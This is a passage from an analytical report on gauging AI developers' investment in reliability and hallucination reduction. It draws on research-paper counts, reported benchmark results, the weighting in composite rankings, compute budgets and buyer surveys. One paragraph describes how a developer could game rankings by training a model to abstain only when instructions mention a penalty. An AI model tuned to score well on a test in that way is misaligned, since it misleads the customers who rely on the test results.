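None of the eight categories is for hallucination. The nearest figures come from a separate keyword search for terms such as "hallucinations", "coding errors" and "factual error", which found 28 university papers and 24 company papers, or about 0.8% of the universities' papers on generative AI and 1.6% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues' better-known figures, 6% for universities and 4% for companies, cover eight risk areas together, including medicine, finance and misinformation. They use these figures to argue that companies neglect the risks of products already in use, but in the search for accuracy terms, the companies' share was twice the universities'.

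The keyword search probably missed many papers, because a paper on calibration or abstention might contain none of the search terms. Only 55% of the accuracy papers were among the 1,178 counted as safety and reliability research, so looking for hallucination work only in that group would have missed almost half of the accuracy papers. Companies also don't publish everything. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a drop in published research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

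The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same sample, so it is not a later count. Other researchers have counted different things. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, looked for papers that discuss any limitation of language models. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted research at ten conferences on the safety of highly capable systems. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, includes a count of papers on "responsible AI".

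| | Period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostikova and colleagues | 2022 to March 2025 | Any limitation of language models | Over 30% of papers on language models by early 2025 |
| Silva | 2020 to 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | From 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers |
| Stanford HAI | 2019 to 2025 | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | About 8% of papers at each of four general conferences in 2025 |

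Both counts include the same four general conferences, but Silva's share rose roughly thirteenfold, while Stanford HAI describes its share as flat since 2019. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. Stanford HAI's definition includes fairness and privacy, which were established subjects before chatbots became popular, while Silva's covers a field that hardly existed at these conferences in 2020.

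Neither count measures work on hallucination. Silva put general reliability research, such as work on robustness and uncertainty, in a separate class to keep it out of the safety figures. Stanford HAI lists factuality and reliability among the dimensions of responsible AI, but its paper count covers four other subjects. Reported growth in safety research could therefore be accurate even if research on wrong answers had shrunk.

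Kostikova and colleagues have a category for hallucination, which came third among the limitations they found, after reasoning and generalisation. But much of the research on limitations is also research on capability, since a paper that introduces a method for better reasoning may first point out that models reason badly. In a hand-labelled sample, 277 of 445 papers mentioned a limitation of language models. Of those, 169 mentioned it briefly, for example to justify a new method, and only nine were entirely about limitations.

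A growing number of papers can also mislead if it isn't compared with the total. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found five papers on invented or faulty code in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 13 in the first half of 2025. But research on language models as a whole was also growing rapidly, and its share of the preprints that Kostikova and colleagues collected rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025.

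### Counting the test results that developers publish

When a company releases a model, it chooses which test results to announce. Stanford HAI took nine capability tests and nine responsible-AI tests and recorded which ones the developers of seven models had reported. The rule is simple: a test counts once if the developer published a result for that model, whatever the score. For three of the models, the count is:

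| | Capability tests reported, of 9 | Responsible-AI tests reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |

Across all seven models, developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and 5 of 63 responsible-AI results. All three models in the table now have successors, so the figures describe what developers did in late 2025.

The gap is large, but it is mostly not between capability and reliability, because most of the responsible-AI tests measure other things. BBQ measures social bias, and StrongREJECT measures whether a model resists attempts to make it help with harmful requests. Only SimpleQA measures factual accuracy. The capability list also includes τ²-bench, a successor to the test that introduced pass^k, a measure of reliability.

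A rule designed for reliability would count a result only if it does at least one of the following:

- reports wrong answers separately from abstentions;
- checks claims against a source;
- compares the model's confidence with its accuracy;
- requires the model to succeed on every attempt.

SimpleQA qualifies if the developer publishes the error share as well as the accuracy. τ²-bench qualifies if the developer reports success over several attempts, but not if it reports only the average for a single attempt. The other 16 tests would usually not qualify, so even a company that reported all 18 would have published little about reliability.

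Such a table may also leave out work that developers do. Stanford HAI cautions that companies run internal evaluations but don't report them on a common set of tests. For example, OpenAI's error rates for GPT-6.1 Terra would count under the reliability rule, but they come from OpenAI's own prompts, so nobody can compare them with another company's results. The table is therefore better evidence that buyers lack comparable figures than that developers neglect the problem.

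Anyone repeating the count for current models should read the same kinds of document for each one. A company may put its capability results in the announcement and its error rates in the system card, the longer technical document that often accompanies a release. A count of announcements alone shows what the company wants readers to notice, but can miss results it disclosed only in the system card.

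Developers can also disclose less while putting in the same effort. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers reveal about their models. According to Stanford HAI, its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. A decline in published reliability results between 2024 and 2025 might therefore reflect greater secrecy rather than less effort.

### Weights in composite rankings

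Many buyers never look at separate tests, because websites combine them into a single ranking. The weight a ranking gives reliability shows what its publisher values and what developers gain by improving it, but not what they spend on it. Stanford HAI reports that the best-known independent evaluators, including Artificial Analysis, Epoch and Arena, mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images or other media.

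Even a ranking that includes a hallucination test may do little to discourage guessing. Suppose a ranking gives weight w to a test scored by the net score, and the rest to tests scored by accuracy. If the model's chance of being right on a question is p, answering questions like it on every test adds, on average,

(1 − w) × p + w × (p − (1 − p)) = p − w(1 − p)

This is the penalty formula from earlier with L equal to w, so answering raises the model's position whenever p is above w/(1 + w). The threshold drops to w/2 if the publisher first converts the net score from a scale of −100 to 100 to a scale of 0 to 100 to match the other tests. An abstention on the hallucination test then scores half a point and a wrong answer scores zero.

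| Weight of the hallucination test | Answering pays above | After conversion to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

With a weight of 10%, a model that answers whenever it has a one-in-ten chance of being right will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains. This assumes that a model is equally cautious on every test. A developer could improve a model's ranking by training it to abstain only when the instructions mention a penalty, but that wouldn't help customers who never mention one.

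Adding up the weights of tests with "hallucination" in their names can also understate how much reliability matters in a ranking. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, the legal test run by Artificial Analysis, gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, however good the rest is. A law firm would probably agree with that rule, since one invented case can ruin a brief. The rule makes accuracy a condition of success at a difficult task, which is closer to how clients judge work than scoring accuracy and capability separately.

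Like accuracy, though, the rule treats declining a task the same as getting it wrong. It encourages a model to check its claims, but it doesn't encourage the model to tell the lawyer when the sources don't answer the question.

### Money and computing

The largest figures, those for capital spending, are the least informative. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year. That money goes mainly into data centres and equipment, which the companies use to train models, answer users' questions and rent computing to other businesses. The same chips can be used to make a model more capable or more reliable, so the spending total doesn't show how effort is divided between the two.

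Tracking how developers use their chips doesn't show how effort is divided either, because longer reasoning, like better search, improves both reliability and capability. It cut the error rate of GPT-5.6 Terra by more than half, and developers also use it to solve harder problems. Larger models know more facts, but they can still guess when they reach the limit of what they know.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of reliability work that can't be identified from spending. In the TruthRL experiment, a training run that penalised wrong answers produced about half as many of them as a run with a right-or-wrong reward. The difference came from the reward, not from a larger computing budget, so the bills for the two runs wouldn't show which one was meant to reduce hallucination.

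Company accounts give some detail about spending, but they don't divide it between reliability and capability. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the company's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Because the company can move machines between these uses, a precise breakdown for one month might be wrong for the next.

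Gan also reports that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include training more capable models, making them more accurate and studying their risks, so the figure doesn't show how much went to each.

The economic model in Gan's paper starts with 50% of computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are easy to misuse, because they are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not measurements of any company. The safety research in the model also aims to prevent people from losing control of AI, which is different from getting a claims deadline right.

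Pledges have the same limitation. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which is research on controlling AI far more capable than people. The pledge doesn't show how much computing power the company later used for this, and some of that research might have no effect on whether a chatbot invents a citation. Gan also cites Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That figure is a recommendation, not an estimate of current spending.

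In a survey of companies that use AI by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 41% of those with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. These budgets cover specialist staff, technical systems and legal advice for every kind of risk, including privacy and discrimination. The insurer could report its own spending more precisely by recording the hours its staff spend grading answers, removing old leaflets and investigating errors.

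An outside funder could ask a developer for similar records. The most useful would list the computing used for training runs whose stated aim was to reduce wrong answers, the cost of grading, and the results before and after. Runs with several aims should go in a separate category, because splitting them between aims by an arbitrary percentage would make the total look more exact than it is.

### Staff and press coverage

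Staff are easier to classify than chips because they have job titles, but titles don't always match the work. Someone on a "factuality" team might spend the year building a harder test, while a product engineer with a general title fixes the retrieval system and prevents thousands of errors. Strauss and colleagues note that companies have been integrating research teams more closely with product teams, which makes staff counts harder to interpret. Job advertisements have the further problem that they show whom a company wants to hire, not what its current staff do.

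Secondhand figures on staffing also need checking. According to Stanford HAI's chapter summary, AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025, but the survey results in the same chapter show that the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. This share doesn't measure how many people hold these jobs, and governance covers far more than wrong answers.

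A better sign of a company's priorities may be who can delay a release. If two testers at the insurer can stop a new version because its error share has doubled, they may have more influence than a team of twenty that only writes reports. An outsider could ask a developer what error rate would have stopped its latest release, and whether errors have ever stopped a release.

Press coverage measures attention rather than effort. A model that solves a famous problem makes a good story, while a fall in wrong answers from 2% to 1% seldom does, even if it took more work. Striking failures also get covered, so articles about hallucination could increase in a year when developers did more to prevent it.

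Databases of AI incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but Stanford HAI warns that the database's coverage favours English-language media and highly visible cases. A separate OECD monitor, which collects incidents from the news automatically, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Stanford HAI's examples include hate speech from a chatbot, scams using fake videos of an actor and imitation shopping websites. Preventing these would require quite different work from reducing false answers, so the totals are poor evidence of how often models hallucinate or how much effort goes into reducing it.

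### Whether reliability gets too little investment

Even if an outsider obtained a full breakdown and found that a developer spent 10% of its budget on reliability, that wouldn't show that 10% was too little. The outsider would also need to know what the money achieves, because reliability is underfunded if the next pound would do more good spent on reliability than on capability.

The insurer can make this comparison for itself. Suppose its model receives 10,000 questions a month about claims deadlines, abstains on 20% and answers 2% wrongly. At the costs used earlier, turning an abstention into a correct answer saves £5, and turning a wrong answer into an abstention saves £45. Halving the abstentions would save £5,000 a month, and halving the wrong answers would save £4,500. If both projects cost the same, the insurer should start by reducing abstentions, even though each wrong answer does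 far more harm than an abstention. If the model answered 4% of questions wrongly, halving the wrong answers would save £9,000 a month, and the insurer should start with those instead.

Nobody can do this calculation for the whole industry with the available indicators, which is one reason the dispute continues.

#### The case that incentives favour impressive results

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial pressure shapes what companies study, and that the companies with the best data on failures in real use have the least reason to publish it. Kalai and co-authors at OpenAI make a related argument about tests that reward guessing. The results developers choose to publish fit this view, as does the Princeton finding that consistency lagged behind accuracy.

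Competition may add to the pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as claiming in its filing that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI development. He also thinks the company plays down in the filing its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The Indian Express, however, reports from the same filing that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, which suggests that it does make some sacrifices. Both accounts concern safety and security, so they are only indirect evidence about factual errors.

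Governments and researchers have made similar arguments about safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the result of a meeting in May with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, aims to encourage enough investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. This shows that many specialists want more investment, but not how much reliability work companies already do or whether hallucination should be a priority within safety research.

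The main reply is that published work is a poor guide to private work. A company that wants to sell to hospitals may spend heavily on accuracy and keep its methods secret. Progress on consistency could also be slow because the problem is hard, even if investment is large.

A stronger argument for underinvestment, which doesn't depend on these indicators, is that errors harm some people who don't pay for the model. If the insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a burst pipe isn't covered, and the customer gives up a valid claim, the insurer saves money. An invented court case wastes the time of a judge who never chose to use AI. When others bear the harm, even a well-informed buyer will pay for less reliability than would be best overall. Regulation, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation can shift some of the harm back to the buyer, but only when someone notices the error.

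#### The case that customers already pay for reliability

A supplier that solved the problem of inaccurate answers would have many willing business customers. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of respondents who considered inaccuracy a relevant risk rose from 60% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, ahead of cybersecurity and every other risk listed. The share whose organisations were actively trying to reduce it rose from 55% to 71%.

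Anthropic's sales show how much buyers can reward a supplier they find useful. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports. By September, the filing's measure of repeat business implied that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900, an increase companies rarely make for a product they find useless in practice.

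Reliability also often improves along with capability. Many of the failures that Queen and Zou retested have faded in newer models, and GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model in ShellBench, was also more consistent than average. On this view, a separate budget for reliability matters less than it seems, because much of the improvement in reliability comes from work on better models anyway.

But it's hard to tell from sales figures what customers are paying for. They may accept errors because the model is fast, or because their staff check its work. Buyers also can't easily pay extra for reliability, because few developers report it on common tests, and error rates are hard to compare when each supplier uses its own prompts. The survey also has limits, since "actively mitigating" inaccuracy could mean anything from a large testing programme to a warning on a web page.

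More capable models don't automatically hallucinate less, either. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1, and Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers and more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience. A model that knows more has to guess on fewer questions, but the developer still has to train it to abstain on those.

Demand for reliable agents remains partly unmet. When Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked about obstacles to using agents fully, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns and 38% named technical limitations. These answers suggest that suppliers could earn more by making agents reliable, but that this incentive has not yet been enough.

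#### The case for hard demonstrations

A third position is that developers are justified in showing what a model can do at its best, because in some work a single success is valuable even after many failures. If a computer program can check mathematical proofs, a model that finds a correct one in a thousand attempts has still produced a proof. The failed attempts cost money but mislead nobody, because the checker rejects them. Requiring success every time would exclude such results.

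Demonstrations can also guide work on reliability. The five best models in Humanity's First Exam solved every family of questions at least once, so a developer can look for the cause of their inconsistency instead of assuming they lack the skill.

People who assess danger also need such evidence. To judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, they need to know if it can ever succeed, since an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. Published research on testing for dangerous capabilities seems scarce. Silva found that such testing was the main subject of only 11 of 2,182 safety papers. Cutting back on hard demonstrations to make room for reliability tests could therefore make some risks harder to see.

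The weakness of this case is that readers may mistake a demonstration for ordinary performance. A film of an agent booking a complicated trip looks the same whether it shows the only attempt or the best of fifty. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, someone who films fifty independent attempts is more than 99% likely to record at least one success, but a customer who tries once has a 90% chance of failure.

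Developers could prevent most of this confusion by publishing the number of attempts, the number of failures, and how they identified the successful ones. The last detail matters most to a buyer. A company can use a system that succeeds once in ten attempts if it has a quick and accurate way to recognise the success, as with a machine-checked proof. The insurer has no such check for a new question about flood cover, so an employee would have to read the policy and all ten answers, which would take longer than answering the customer directly.
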